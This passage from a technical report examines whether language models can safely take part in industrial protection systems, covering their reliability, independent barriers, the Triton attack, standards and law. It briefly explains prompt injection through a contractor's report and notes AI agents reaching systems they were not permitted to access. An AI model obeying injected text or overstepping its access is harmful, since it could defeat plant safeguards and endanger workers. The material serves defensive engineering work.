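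Ordinary safety software seldom meets the same test. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately demonstrated its reliability to an assessor, and the standard IEC 61508 recommends development methods instead. It is therefore fair to object to requiring 3,000 clean demands from a language model and none from the vessel's trip. But an engineer can also read the trip's single comparison and test it across the whole range. Ladkin and Littlewood consider statistics alone rarely sufficient and usually want knowledge of the software's internal design as well. Nobody can yet read a safety rule out of a language model's billions of parameters with any confidence, so the case for its reliability has to rest almost entirely on statistics.

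### Its answers vary and take time

Language models, as vendors usually serve them, don't give repeatable answers or have a known response time, but the owner can remove many of the causes.

| Cause of variation or delay | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Random choice among likely tokens | Temperature zero, or a fixed random seed |
| Other users' requests in the same batch | A local server that runs one request at a time, or arithmetic that gives the same result in any batch |
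| Text that the server has cached from earlier requests | Switching off the cache |
| The vendor's changes to the model | A frozen local copy |
| Network delays and outages | Local hosting |
| Long answers | A limit on length, with a safe default if no decision arrives in time |
| A small change in the input that changes the answer | Neither fixed settings nor local hosting |
| A wrong answer that repeats every time | Neither fixed settings nor local hosting |

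To save time, a server may cache its calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another request starts the same way. This reuse is easy to overlook, but *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that it can change the answer even at temperature zero and with every request running alone. It also notes that LMSYS measured the speed of its repeatable mode with the cache off, so the 34% slowdown doesn't include the time a working cache would have saved.

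*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical differences hardly affect tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but have a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. If "trip" and "wait" are almost equally likely, rounding may determine which one the model outputs. Engineers can make the result repeatable, but the model would still assign the two words almost equal probabilities.

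Making answers repeatable can also slow them down. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a server handled 11 requests at 931 tokens per second, or about 85 for each. When one request needed a repeatable answer, the existing method slowed all of them, and the total fell to about 415 tokens per second, or 38 for each. On the invented vessel, the transmitter, logic and valve use 11 of the 40 seconds between the trip point and the design limit, which leaves 29 for a decision. A 200-token answer would fit at either speed, taking about 2 seconds at the faster and 5 at the slower. A model that first writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning would take too long at either speed, 35 seconds at the faster and 79 at the slower.

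On the grid, the time limit is far stricter. A distance relay and its breaker can clear a nearby fault in 0.08 seconds, enough time for the faster server to produce about seven tokens. A language model of this kind would be too slow to replace the relay even if it were always right. In a slow chemical process, whether the delay matters depends on how quickly the hazard develops. A tank like the one at Buncefield, which took hours to fill, would leave plenty of time.

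The last two rows of the table are more serious. If the vessel's trip acts at 26 bar, an engineer knows that it will also act at 27, because the logic compares the pressure with a limit. The engineer can't assume the same of a language model, which might recommend a trip at 26.1 bar but advise waiting at 26.2, and give the same two answers every time.

### Invented facts and hidden instructions

A likely statement can be false, so an assistant that has never seen the vessel's data sheet may still give a wrong trip limit, such as 36 bar, in the same confident style as a correct one. Adding the data sheet to the prompt makes this less likely, but the model can still misread the sheet or combine it with figures from another vessel, and the answer looks the same to the operator. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) reports similar problems with control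 code, though its examples come from GPT-4, which is several generations old.

Someone may also deliberately try to make the model give a wrong answer. A model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. If a contractor's report contains an instruction to describe a transmitter as faulty, the assistant may follow it instead of just summarizing the report. Security engineers call this prompt injection. Developers can make it less likely to succeed by training models to resist it and by filtering documents, but they can't guarantee that it will fail. The vessel's trip takes only a pressure reading as input, so text in a report can't affect it. An attacker would have to falsify the reading or change the program.

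Prompt injection also undermines the independence of protective layers. If the operator relies on an assistant to interpret the alarm and the same model decides whether to trip, one misleading document could defeat both layers at once, as one stuck transmitter did in the earlier example.

In joint guidance published on 3 December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and their partner agencies wrote that AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They gave two reasons: AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and it can invent facts. Their table of risks includes this warning under reliability and lists prompt injection separately, as a cybersecurity risk. The partners were the NSA's AI security centre, the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany,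 the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and BP and several security companies contributed.

The guidance is voluntary and overrides no existing law, so ignoring the sentence would not in itself break any rule. The agencies offer no failure rate or test result to support it, and no threshold at which they would change their minds. It is best read as the shared judgement of nine agencies, expressed with unusual firmness. It also does not cover an operator who follows an assistant's advice, because the operator has formally made the decision. The NSA's announcement (NSA, 2025) lists human involvement in critical decisions among the main safeguards, but a person who can't check the advice in time adds little protection.

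### Newer models perform well

The agencies wrote in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, reports that one model kept a simulated chemical plant within its limits in all 39 test runs, and concludes that this contradicts the view that language models are too random for such work. Random sampling evidently didn't prevent good decisions, and variation in output is a poor reason on its own to exclude a model from a slow process. But Alhazmi did not repeat the runs with fresh samples from the model, so there is little evidence on how much its output varies.

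The software in that experiment gave the model the plant's measurements, so missing information was not an obstacle. The experiment didn't test resistance to hidden instructions, because the model received no documents from outsiders. The question of proof also remains open. The plant would otherwise have tripped in only 15 of the 39 runs, and 15 demands without a failure put the failure rate below about 18% at best. Even that figure is generous, because the 15 runs covered only five scenarios, each with three patterns of measurement noise. A bound of 18% doesn't reach even SIL 1, and *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that there is no SIL 0 below it. Alhazmi claims no safety integrity level and leaves the plant's safety system in place.

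High benchmark scores don't show how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Zhao explains this by comparing difficult benchmarks to the tests programmers use to find faults, which favour hard cases. Du and Chan make a related point about physical systems, where a wrong output can do irreversible damage. Engineers there need a limit on the model's error, which a better average doesn't provide.

The reasons against involving a model are also weaker if it can only add a shutdown and never prevent one. Such a model could watch for the fire while the ordinary trip keeps working. If it missed the fire, the vessel would be no worse off, provided that nobody had removed another safeguard because of the model. False alarms would still matter, because each would stop production, and accidents are more common during shutdowns and restarts. If the model reviewed the vessel once a minute, or 525,600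 times a year, a false shutdown in one of every 100,000 reviews would mean about five unnecessary trips a year. By the 3/n rule, it would take 300,000 reviews without a false shutdown to show that the rate was that low.

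## How is protection kept separate from an AI assistant?

A model that may only add a shutdown still needs a connection to the plant, and an engineer has to make sure that the connection can do nothing else. On the invented vessel, the engineer can do this by adding one electrical contact, which the model's computer can open, to the wire from the trip's logic unit to the feed valve's solenoid. Opening either this contact or the logic unit's own cuts power to the solenoid and shuts the feed. If the logic unit has opened its contact, closing the model's contact has no effect, so the model's output cannot hold the feed open.

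Most assistants need more than one wire, because they read measurements, suggest set points and run on computers with other connections. Plants therefore put several barriers between the protective trip and the outside world. In 2026, AI agents reached systems they were not permitted to access, which is a reason to prefer physical limits to written instructions.

### From the trip outward

The innermost barrier is the trip's own transmitter, logic unit and shutoff valve. Suppose an assistant with access to the ordinary controller raises the set point to 29 bar. The controller closes the outlet valve and the pressure climbs, but the trip still shuts the feed at 26 bar because no part of it depends on the controller. But separate equipment doesn't protect the trip limit itself, because anyone who can load a new program into the logic unit can raise it from 26 to 36 bar.

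Many safety controllers have a key switch for this reason. The controller normally refuses a new program until someone walks to the cabinet and turns the key from the run position to the program position. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) recommends locked cabinets, regular audits of the keys, and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a key is in the program position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds that staff should remove the key and secure it. But engineers also have to turn the key for legitimate changes, and the controller will then accept a mistaken program as readily as a correct one.

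That program comes from an engineering workstation, the computer that runs the vendor's programming software. The FBI advises owners never to connect it to any network except the safety network, and to scan every USB drive or disc before use. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is slightly less strict and allows laptops to move from another network to the safety network after "proper sanitation". An isolated workstation can't reach a language model on a vendor's server, but an engineer can still generate code on an office computer and carry it across on a USB drive. A malware scanner would probably pass code that sets a trip limit of 36 bar, because it doesn't check whether settings are correct.

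Staff also need a way to disable the trip while they test its transmitter, and a bypass permit controls this. On the invented vessel, the permit states the reason, the substitute protection and the time when the bypass must end, and a second person has to approve it. The technician who got the diagnosis of a drifting transmitter from an assistant would have to show the approver evidence of drift, such as a reading that differs from that of the control system's own transmitter. The time limit matters because a bypass forgotten for a month disables the trip for 19 times as long as hidden transmitter failures do in an average year. The permit is weakest when the approver relies on the same assistant as the technician.

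The owner divides the network into zones and restricts the traffic between them. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four US government departments and agencies, recommends separate zones for control and safety systems. Zero trust means that being inside the network is not enough to give a computer access. Remote users should enter only through a jump host, a hardened computer that checks their identity with more than a password and can record what they do. Owners can also set read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller, so an assistant's account could read the vessel's pressure but not change its set point.

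How well these controls work depends on how they are configured. CISA warns that people can bridge an air gap (the absence of any network connection), misconfigure a virtual network or write firewall rules that allow too much. It advises against buying equipment that relies on isolation alone. A jump host also does little to stop a bad command from an authorized user, and an assistant working inside an engineer's session has the engineer's rights.

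A one-way gateway, or data diode, enforces the direction of traffic in hardware. The plant side may have a light source and the office side a light detector, with no fibre for a return signal. Reversing the link would require rebuilding it, whereas someone can change a firewall rule by mistake from a keyboard. The FBI recommends such a gateway for any application that needs data from the safety system. The gateway does not block a vendor's separate remote connection, a USB drive, or a person who reads advice on one side and acts on it on the other.

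### Data out, no standing way in

In their 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes selected data or summaries out and the AI system has no persistent access to the plant. An attacker who takes over the AI system then has no permanent path in. If the data go to a business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfer through audited staging buffers, intermediate stores where the owner can check what has left.

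The agencies give the example of a program that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. It has read-only access to plant data and produces recommendations, and the owner logs its inputs and outputs. The agencies suggest putting recommendations from passive systems like this through the plant's existing change management.

The agencies' advice on active control is looser. They say owners should "limit" AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays, but they don't forbid it. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. On the invented vessel, a person who approves each set point could stop a bad one before it takes effect, while someone who only watches the screen might not notice it until the alarm sounds, 20 seconds before the trip.

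Sending data out of the plant also gives attackers a new target. CISA and its partners single out network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information, which stay useful to an attacker for years. They also warn that a central store of plant data could help someone plan a more precise attack. An assistant needs some of these documents to answer questions about a trip, so the owner has to decide which ones are necessary.

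Another difficulty is that some vendors now build AI into industrial devices, and it may need an internet connection to work. Such a device would be on the plant side of the gateway from the day it was installed. The agencies advise owners to ask whether the product can run on site without a continuous connection, and to insist on being able to switch the AI features off.

### Triton

The 2017 Triton attack tested several of these barriers at a real plant. It did not involve a language model, but the attackers reached the equipment that an assistant must never be able to change. According to the FBI, they entered a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, moved through its office and operational networks, and installed malware on its Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers. The malware gave them complete remote control of the controllers.

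The plant therefore had separate safety controllers, but a network path led to them. According to CISA's advisory, which the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces, the malware needed both unrestricted access to the safety network and the controller's key switch in the program position. Even after reaching the network, the attackers could not have installed the malware this way if the key had been in the run position.

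The plant failed safe, shutting down automatically when several controllers detected an anomaly, and a later investigation found the malware. The U.S. government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute and has charged one of the institute's employees. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting Critical Infrastructure Worldwide*, prosecutors allege that the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal, but instead caused two emergency shutdowns. No court had tested these allegations when the department published them.

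The shutdowns offer little reassurance. The FBI traces the anomaly to bugs in the malware, so the controllers might not have caught a version without them. A controller's self-checks also wouldn't detect a wrong trip limit in generated code, because a wrong limit, such as 36 bar, is still a valid number.

Schneider Electric fixed the weakness in a new controller version in June 2018 and strengthened later versions. In March 2022, the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and vulnerable. Its recommendations on keys, cabinets and workstations covered safety systems of every make, because someone could design a similar attack against another product. The FBI also reported that the attackers had returned to a file server after August 2017 to look for information on how the plant had responded.

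Owners also have to decide in advance what to do if they find an intruder on a safety network. CISA suggests that shutting the plant down proactively can limit the harm to a financial loss. If the intruder has reached only a disconnected engineering workstation, the owner may reasonably keep the plant running.

### The same barriers in a substation

A grid operator can't isolate a substation as completely as a refinery can isolate its safety system, because control-centre staff have to open and close the substation's breakers remotely. Separation there depends on keeping the relay's trip function, its settings and the remote commands apart from one another.

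In a conventional substation, a wire runs from the relay to the breaker's trip coil. The overcurrent relay in the earlier example trips 0.3 seconds after a 4,000-ampere fault begins, even if a data link fails or an assistant in the control centre makes a bad suggestion. Some newer substations send the trip signal over a local network instead of a dedicated wire, and that network needs as much isolation as a safety network in a refinery.

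Access to the settings is more dangerous. If someone copies an AI-generated pickup value of 4,400 amperes into the relay, the relay doesn't trip for the 4,000-ampere fault because the current is below the pickup. The next relay towards the power station, with its multiplier of 0.2, opens its breaker after about 0.6 seconds and disconnects more customers. Many relays have separate passwords for reading and changing settings, and an owner can require a visit to the substation for every change. CISA recommends a second proof of identity before anyone changes the logic of a critical system, and notes that physical access often serves as that proof. An assistant can work usefully from an exported copy of the settings, with no connection to the relay.

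Remote commands are the hardest to restrict. Relays detect faults and have no general rule against opening a healthy line, so an unnecessary "open" command can black out customers while every relay works correctly. If a command closes a breaker onto a line that still has a fault, the relay trips again, but the equipment has to withstand the fault current a second time. Technicians working on site can block remote commands by turning a switch to "local", but the control centre can't operate the breaker while the switch is in that position. CISA writes that most operational networks run without authentication or encryption, so many devices will accept a correctly formatted command from any source. An owner who wants an assistant at the control centre therefore has good reason to keep it off the network that carries the commands and have an operator issue them.

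### A checked way back in

If data can only leave the plant, software outside needs a person to relay its suggestions. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has designed a controlled return path as part of the NAMUR Open Architecture, which keeps the plant's existing layers of control and adds a second channel beside them. Pakala and Diedrich (2024) explain that the channel was added because the existing layers are so tightly coupled that a new technology would otherwise require changes at every level.

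The architecture has three domains. Core process control contains the existing controllers and operator screens. Plant-specific monitoring and optimization belongs to the plant's owner and acts as a buffer. Central monitoring and optimization can be outside the plant. The abstract in NAMUR's *NE 177 is newly published* (2021) describes a security gateway that carries data out of core process control but not back in. Recommendation NE 178 covers the return path, a separate function called Verification of Request. NAMUR's *WG 2.8 Automation Architectures* dates NE 178 to March 2025.

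Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept using Pro-Active Asset Administration*, demonstrated the function on a water tank, working from published details of the draft. A program outside asks the plant to close the valve that lets water into the tank. The request then goes through these steps:

1. **Authentication and authorization.** The requester identifies itself to a server, which checks its right to make requests. A failed login gets no reply.
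2. **Verification.** The server tests the request against yes-or-no rules that the plant's owner has written.
3. **Mapping.** Software translates the request into a specific change, here to the switch of valve 0041. The requester doesn't need to know how the plant is wired.
4. **Acceptance.** Software checks whether the plant is ready for the change, including whether any staff it requires are present.
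5. **Mapping verification.** Software checks the translated change against the current state of the plant. In the demonstration, it reads the water level and refuses to close the valve if the level is below the midpoint between the tank's two limits. If a request involves several changes and one of them is impossible, it rejects them all.

The change goes to the controller only after the last step. The servers record each request and each reply, along with the time. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* lists the same sequence of checks for the final recommendation, and adds that the replies show the requester the request's progress without revealing the plant's internal design.

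The requester in the demonstration could make only two requests, to open the inlet valve or to close it. This restriction is useful for a language model because the plant receives one of these two requests or nothing, however much text the model writes. The demonstration shows how the steps fit together on one tank, but it doesn't measure how many bad requests they would stop.

The rules for checking an assistant's requests have to prevent dangerous changes, and the obvious rule may not. Suppose the owner of the invented vessel accepts any set point below the 24-bar alarm. An assistant's request for 23 bar would pass every check, although it would halve the time between a blockage and the trip. Capping the set point at 20.5 bar would leave the operator at least 55 of the original 60 seconds. Someone has to work out that cap from the process before the assistant makes its first request.

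Some external programs adjust set points continuously, so requesting each change separately is impractical. Model predictive control, for example, uses a mathematical model of the process to calculate the next settings. NAMUR covers these programs in another recommendation, NE 194. The control system checks each incoming value against limits on its size, its rate of change and how long it may stay unchanged. A watchdog detects when the external program has stopped responding, and a defined fallback then takes over. An owner could connect a language model in the same way, but the checks would test only its numbers and would miss a harmful value within the limits.

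### What the assistant may touch on the vessel

With these barriers in place, the owner of the invented vessel could give an assistant the following access.

| Item | What the assistant can read | What it can suggest | Who or what makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure and valve positions | A copy outside the gateway | An explanation or a forecast | No change to make |
| Set point, normally 20 bar | The current value | A value between 19.5 and 20.5 bar | The controller, after Verification of Request |
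| Alarm limit, 24 bar | The current value | A written proposal | A control engineer, after management of change |
| Trip limit, 26 bar | The current value | A written proposal | A safety engineer with the key, after management of change |
| Trip bypass | Whether it is active | A test or repair that may need one | A technician with an approved permit |

The assistant never writes to the last three items. A written proposal for the trip limit goes through management of change, the formal review before anyone alters equipment, logic or procedures. CISA describes a review by engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff, then formal approval, and a full backup immediately before and after the change. The barriers ensure that this review takes place, but the reviewers still have to find any mistake. If the assistant proposes 36 bar, the safety reviewer should compare it with the vessel's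 design limit of 30 bar and reject it.

### What separation costs

The assistant gets less information. If the gateway sends a new copy of the pressure once a minute and the outlet blocks just after a copy has left, the assistant still has a reading of 20 bar when the pressure reaches 26 and the trip acts. Sending a copy every second reduces the error to 0.1 bar, but the assistant still can't request a measurement that the owner left off the export list. Without the position of the outlet valve, it can't easily distinguish a blockage from a valve that the controller has closed by mistake. The plant side also gets no confirmation that a message has arrived, so engineers have to repeat messages, or number them to reveal losses.

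Updates are also slower. CISA notes that industrial systems often need a scheduled shutdown before staff can install a patch, and that management of change almost always takes longer than the equivalent office process. An isolated assistant will fall behind the vendor's current model unless someone brings in and tests each new version. The delay helps safety because the plant keeps using the version its engineers tested, but it also leaves known security flaws open for longer.

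Separation also requires duplicate equipment. The owner has to buy, calibrate and repair a separate transmitter, logic unit and valve for the trip, and the safety network needs its own workstation. A single device for both control and protection would cost less, but the two would no longer be independent.

Strict barriers can also lock out people who need access. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and accepts special accounts that let staff bypass the normal restrictions in a crisis. An intruder or an AI assistant that obtained the password could use those accounts too, so the agency recommends making them short-lived and auditing them strictly.

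## What do standards and laws say about AI in safety functions?

The owner of the hypothetical vessel decided what its assistant may read, suggest and change. Standards and laws limit that decision less than one might expect, partly because many of them predate the use of language models. The limits depend largely on whether the assistant only answers operators' questions, drafts the procedure for shutting the vessel down, or produces output that can change the 26-bar trip limit.

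*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the IEC's draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, describes IEC publications as recommendations for international use. They become binding when a law, a regulator or a contract requires them.

### An old entry on AI in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable systems that carry out safety functions in any industry. The second edition of its software part, IEC (2010), includes a table that grades design techniques at each safety integrity level (SIL). The table lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, and gives no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

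The entry covers only AI that corrects faults, though Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post, treats it as guidance on AI in general. A developer may still use a technique rated "not recommended", but has to give reasons and agree them with the assessor. The vessel's trip reaches only SIL 1 with its single valve, so the rating would not apply there. The standard's other requirements for specifying, testing and verifying software would still apply, and a language model would have trouble meeting them.

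The third edition is near publication. IEC registered the final text of the software part on 1 June 2026. IEC (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the general part and still marks the edition as in development. Until IEC publishes it, the 2010 edition remains current.

The new edition adds few rules of its own on AI. IEC's 2025 draft of the software part covers AI only by referring to outside guidance. But the same part applies to software that engineers use to develop a safety system, and IEC says the final version has a new annex on "off-line support tools". An assistant that drafts trip logic would probably count as such a tool. IEC's draft definitions distinguish direct verification of a tool's output, which relies on no other software tool, from indirect verification, which does. An engineer who compares a proposed limit of 36 bar with the vessel's printed data sheet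 verifies it directly, while one who runs it through a simulator verifies it indirectly and also has to trust the simulator.

### Classes of technology and levels of use

For AI, the draft relies on a classification from *Artificial intelligence*, a technical report known as TR 5469, which IEC published in January 2024 with ISO, the general international standards body. The report is guidance and offers the classification only as an example. It also notes that existing functional-safety standards mostly don't cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

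The technology class depends on whether developers can show that the software has the properties a safety function needs. Existing functional-safety standards are enough for Class I. They only partly cover Class II, but developers can fill the gap with additional methods. For Class III, nobody knew of a sufficient set of methods when the report appeared. One product can contain components of different classes. The program library that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the network itself, such as a language model, is more likely to be Class II or III because its parameters are too complex for anyone to understand and check.

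The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical edition of the report, defines six usage levels according to how close the AI is to the safety function.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make automatic decisions | A model decides when to close the feed valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no automatic decisions | A model diagnoses faults in the trip's transmitter |
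| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model writes the trip logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | A model helps to design a display of the trip's status |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model suggests set points |
| D | Outside it, with no effect because of sufficient separation | A model reads exported data for energy accounts |

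Level C explicitly includes AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. Raising the vessel's set point from 20 to 23 bar is an example, because disturbances that used to peak at 24 bar would now reach the trip.

For a Class III technology, the boundary between Levels C and D matters most. At Level D, the owner can apply the ordinary concepts of functional safety whatever the class. At every other level, the classification offers no adequate set of methods for Class III. The owner of a language model therefore has a strong reason to argue that it belongs at Level D, and that argument depends on how well the model is separated from the safety function. The report also restricts Levels A1 to C to models that finish learning before they go into service, so a model that keeps training on plant data fits only at Level D.

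The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 leaves some doubt about whether it covers Class III software. Its general part applies to Class I, and to Class II when combined with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't list Class III software, but a note allows safety integrity levels for the hardware that runs it.

According to BSI, Britain's standards body, TS 22440 will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional protection around an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It was still being drafted in 2026, and ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains the examples, on 11 April. The new IEC 61508 could therefore be published before some of the requirements it depends on for Class II components.

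The draft software part lists Classes II and III together among the software it applies to, and BSI reproduces the list word for word. This wording doesn't fit well with the general part. It may be a drafting slip that the final text corrects, but it concerns the class that many language models would probably belong to.

### IEC 61511 and separation

According to ISA (2024), a professional society for automation, IEC 61508 is mainly for companies that develop safety products, while IEC 61511 applies to process plants. The vessel's owner would therefore work mostly with IEC 61511. IEC (2026) sells the 2016 version of the standard's main part, with a 2017 amendment.

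IEC 61511 requires the owner either to make the ordinary control system meet the requirements for a safety system or to keep it separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system's integrity. This applies whatever software the control system runs, even if an assistant is connected to the controller. The standard also limits the credit for a protective action by the ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction in risk. That limit would apply to an assistant working through the vessel's controller, however well it performed in tests.

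The requirement still allows data to pass between the systems. A similar but more specific clause for industrial furnaces appears in the ISO 13577 series, as reproduced on the Czech product-standards site nlfnorm.cz. It requires sensors that are independent of process control, and lets the systems exchange operating information if this cannot compromise the protection. It also requires that cutting power produce the safe state, as on the vessel.

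Neither IEC standard is itself law. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a blog post by the software company Gofore, notes that IEC 61508 is not harmonized under any EU directive, so following it doesn't create a legal presumption that a product complies. In the United States, federal process safety rules require plants with large quantities of certain hazardous chemicals to follow recognized good engineering practice, which in many plants includes IEC 61511. The same rules require written procedures for managing changes to technology, equipment and operating procedures, whether an engineer or a language model suggested the change.

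### European law

The EU AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function for a product or AI system, or one whose failure endangers people or property. Annex III classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

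Chemical plants are not on that list. An AI system that operates the example vessel's trip falls under Annex III if the vessel is in a gas supply station, but not if it is in a paint factory. The paint factory's system might still be covered by a separate provision of the Act, which applies to AI safety components of products such as pressure equipment that already need an independent assessment under EU law.

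High-risk AI systems are permitted, but the provider has to manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. An amending law postponed these duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also changed other parts of the Act, so the amended text is the one to check for definitions.

Human oversight may add less protection than the Act's list of duties suggests. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that a person in the loop sometimes doesn't reduce risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too cautiously. An operator on the vessel might likewise cancel a sensible shutdown because it seems too cautious.

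The owner can also take on the provider's duties. If the gas supplier connects a general-purpose assistant sold for office work to the trip, it changes the system's intended purpose. Under the Act, this can make the supplier the provider of a high-risk system, with duties to document and test it. The supplier would find it hard to produce that documentation for another company's model.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers safety components for machines, including software sold separately. A compressor counts as a machine, although the plain pressure vessel it feeds does not. If a component performs a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, an independent body must assess it, so the maker can't certify it alone.

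The term "self-evolving" may not cover a language model whose parameters are fixed after training. Its behaviour came from machine learning, but the model doesn't evolve in service in the ordinary sense. If the term covers only models that keep learning, a fixed model is exempt from the requirement, even though it is no easier to check. A cautious manufacturer would get the independent assessment anyway.

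### Nuclear plants and grids

The nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published a joint paper in 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets out principles and creates no new requirements. The regulators suggest judging a system by the consequences if the AI fails and by how much the AI does without human involvement. This approach resembles the usage levels in TR 5469, but it doesn't define a threshold for developers to meet.

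Older nuclear rules are binding and much stricter. US regulations require reactor protection systems to meet IEEE standards under which a failure in another system must not prevent the protection from acting. A US reactor's licence also normally includes its main trip limits, so changing one generally requires the regulator's approval. That requirement already bars an AI assistant from adjusting such a limit by itself, even without an AI-specific rule.

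NERC's published work on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is guidance for North American grid operators. Its reliability standards, however, are mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. One of them, PRC-027-1, requires owners to have a process for developing relay settings that includes reviewing them, whatever their source. That review should catch a bad proposal from an AI assistant, such as the 4,400-ampere pickup in the earlier example.

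### Three uses of an assistant

The table applies the texts to the vessel as part of a gas supply station in the EU. It separates changes to the trip limit that an engineer loads from those the AI makes directly, because an engineer has a chance to reject a proposed value. The entries are interpretations, since no court or standards committee has ruled on these examples.

| Use | Level in TR 5469 | EU AI Act | Separation and change control |
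|---|---|---|---|
| Answers operators' questions | D, or C if the answers affect how the plant runs | Probably not high-risk | Read-only access is compatible with IEC 61511 |
| Drafts a shutdown procedure | Probably C | Unclear | Staff review the procedure before use |
| Proposes a trip limit that an engineer loads | B1 or B2 | Probably not high-risk, but arguable | Management of change |
| Writes a trip limit directly to the logic unit | A1 | High-risk | Conflicts with independence and with review before each change |

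The texts agree most clearly on the last row. An assistant that can rewrite the limit is part of the safety function, and under IEC 61511 it would itself have to meet the requirements for a safety system. If it belongs to Class III, TR 5469 offers no adequate methods for showing that it meets them. The AI Act would still allow the assistant if the provider fulfilled the high-risk duties, so complying with the Act would not be enough to satisfy the engineering standards. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners is more direct than any of these texts and advises against using language models for safety decisions at all.

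When an engineer loads the limit, the trip remains a fixed comparison and the assistant is a development tool. The level is less certain. The finished trip closes the valve automatically, which suggests B1, but someone could argue for B2 because the model makes no decision once the engineer has loaded the number. The choice matters little in practice because the classification treats both levels alike in each technology class. For Class III, it offers no adequate methods at either level. The engineer can still avoid relying on the model by working out the limit independently from the vessel's design data and treating the model's number only as a suggestion.

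A shutdown procedure is harder to classify because people carry it out. TR 5469 deals with protective devices and provides no method for using AI in the risk-reduction step of giving information to users. A generated procedure resembles that step more than a trip. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 accepts that a person can be part of a safety system but doesn't cover the related human factors in detail. Under the AI Act, a drafting assistant might be exempt as a tool for preparatory tasks if it poses no significant risk. The exemption would be easier to defend for a routine shutdown planned for next month than for instructions that an operator requests during an emergency and follows at once.

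An assistant that only answers questions can still be hard to classify. In the earlier example, a technician bypassed the vessel's trip because of an assistant's answer. The assistant had no connection to the logic unit, so one could call this Level D, but its answer led to the loss of the safety function. That is a larger effect than the change in demand rate that TR 5469 gives as an example of Level C. The AI Act's broad wording about failures that endanger people could also cover a wrong answer. But an introductory passage in the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it, such as water-pressure monitoring. On that reading, an assistant for general questions is outside the high-risk category. One that the supplier sells specifically to diagnose trips would be closer to that category, even if both use the same model and give the same answer.

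## Can a language model help to write protection logic and settings?

If an assistant proposes a wrong trip limit and an engineer loads it, the error stays in the plant's logic. Engineers made such mistakes long before language models existed, and one such mistake cut power to part of London in August 2003.

### The London and Birmingham power cuts

*Report on Support Investigations into Recent Blackouts in London and West Midlands* (2004), which the consultants PB Power wrote for the energy regulator, traces the London power cut to Wimbledon substation. A contractor was renewing the protection of a 275-kilovolt circuit to New Cross. The design reused an existing overcurrent relay with a 5-ampere input. Less than a month before the circuit returned to service in May 2001, the contractor ordered a replacement with a 1-ampere input, and the investigators did not find out why.

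Such a relay measures a small copy of the line current, which a current transformer supplies. PB Power's figures imply that the copy was 1,200 times smaller. The engineer sets the threshold as a fraction of the relay's rated input, here 0.85:

5-ampere relay: 0.85 × 5 × 1,200 = 5,100 amperes on the line

1-ampere relay: 0.85 × 1 × 1,200 = 1,020 amperes on the line

Both relays accept a setting of 0.85, so entering it did not expose the error. The load had never exceeded about 714 amperes, so the error went unnoticed for over two years. On 28 August 2003, control-room staff misread an ambiguous alarm at another substation and switched out a circuit there. The load at Wimbledon rose to about 1,460 amperes. The cable could easily carry that, but the relay tripped. Ofgem's *Statement by the Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2004) reports that 476,000 customers lost power and that London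 lost about a fifth of its demand. The grid company restored supplies to the transmission system within 37 minutes, and the regulator found no breach of its licence.

Tests should have caught the wrong relay. The grid company's procedure required staff to check the relay's rating and test it with the settings it would have in service. The contractor followed a different procedure, which tested the relay with nearly every setting except the ones it would have in service. The settings sheet listed a 5-ampere relay and the test record listed a 1-ampere one, but apparently nobody compared them. The grid company had also planned to witness every test, but it later chose to watch only some and did not watch this one.

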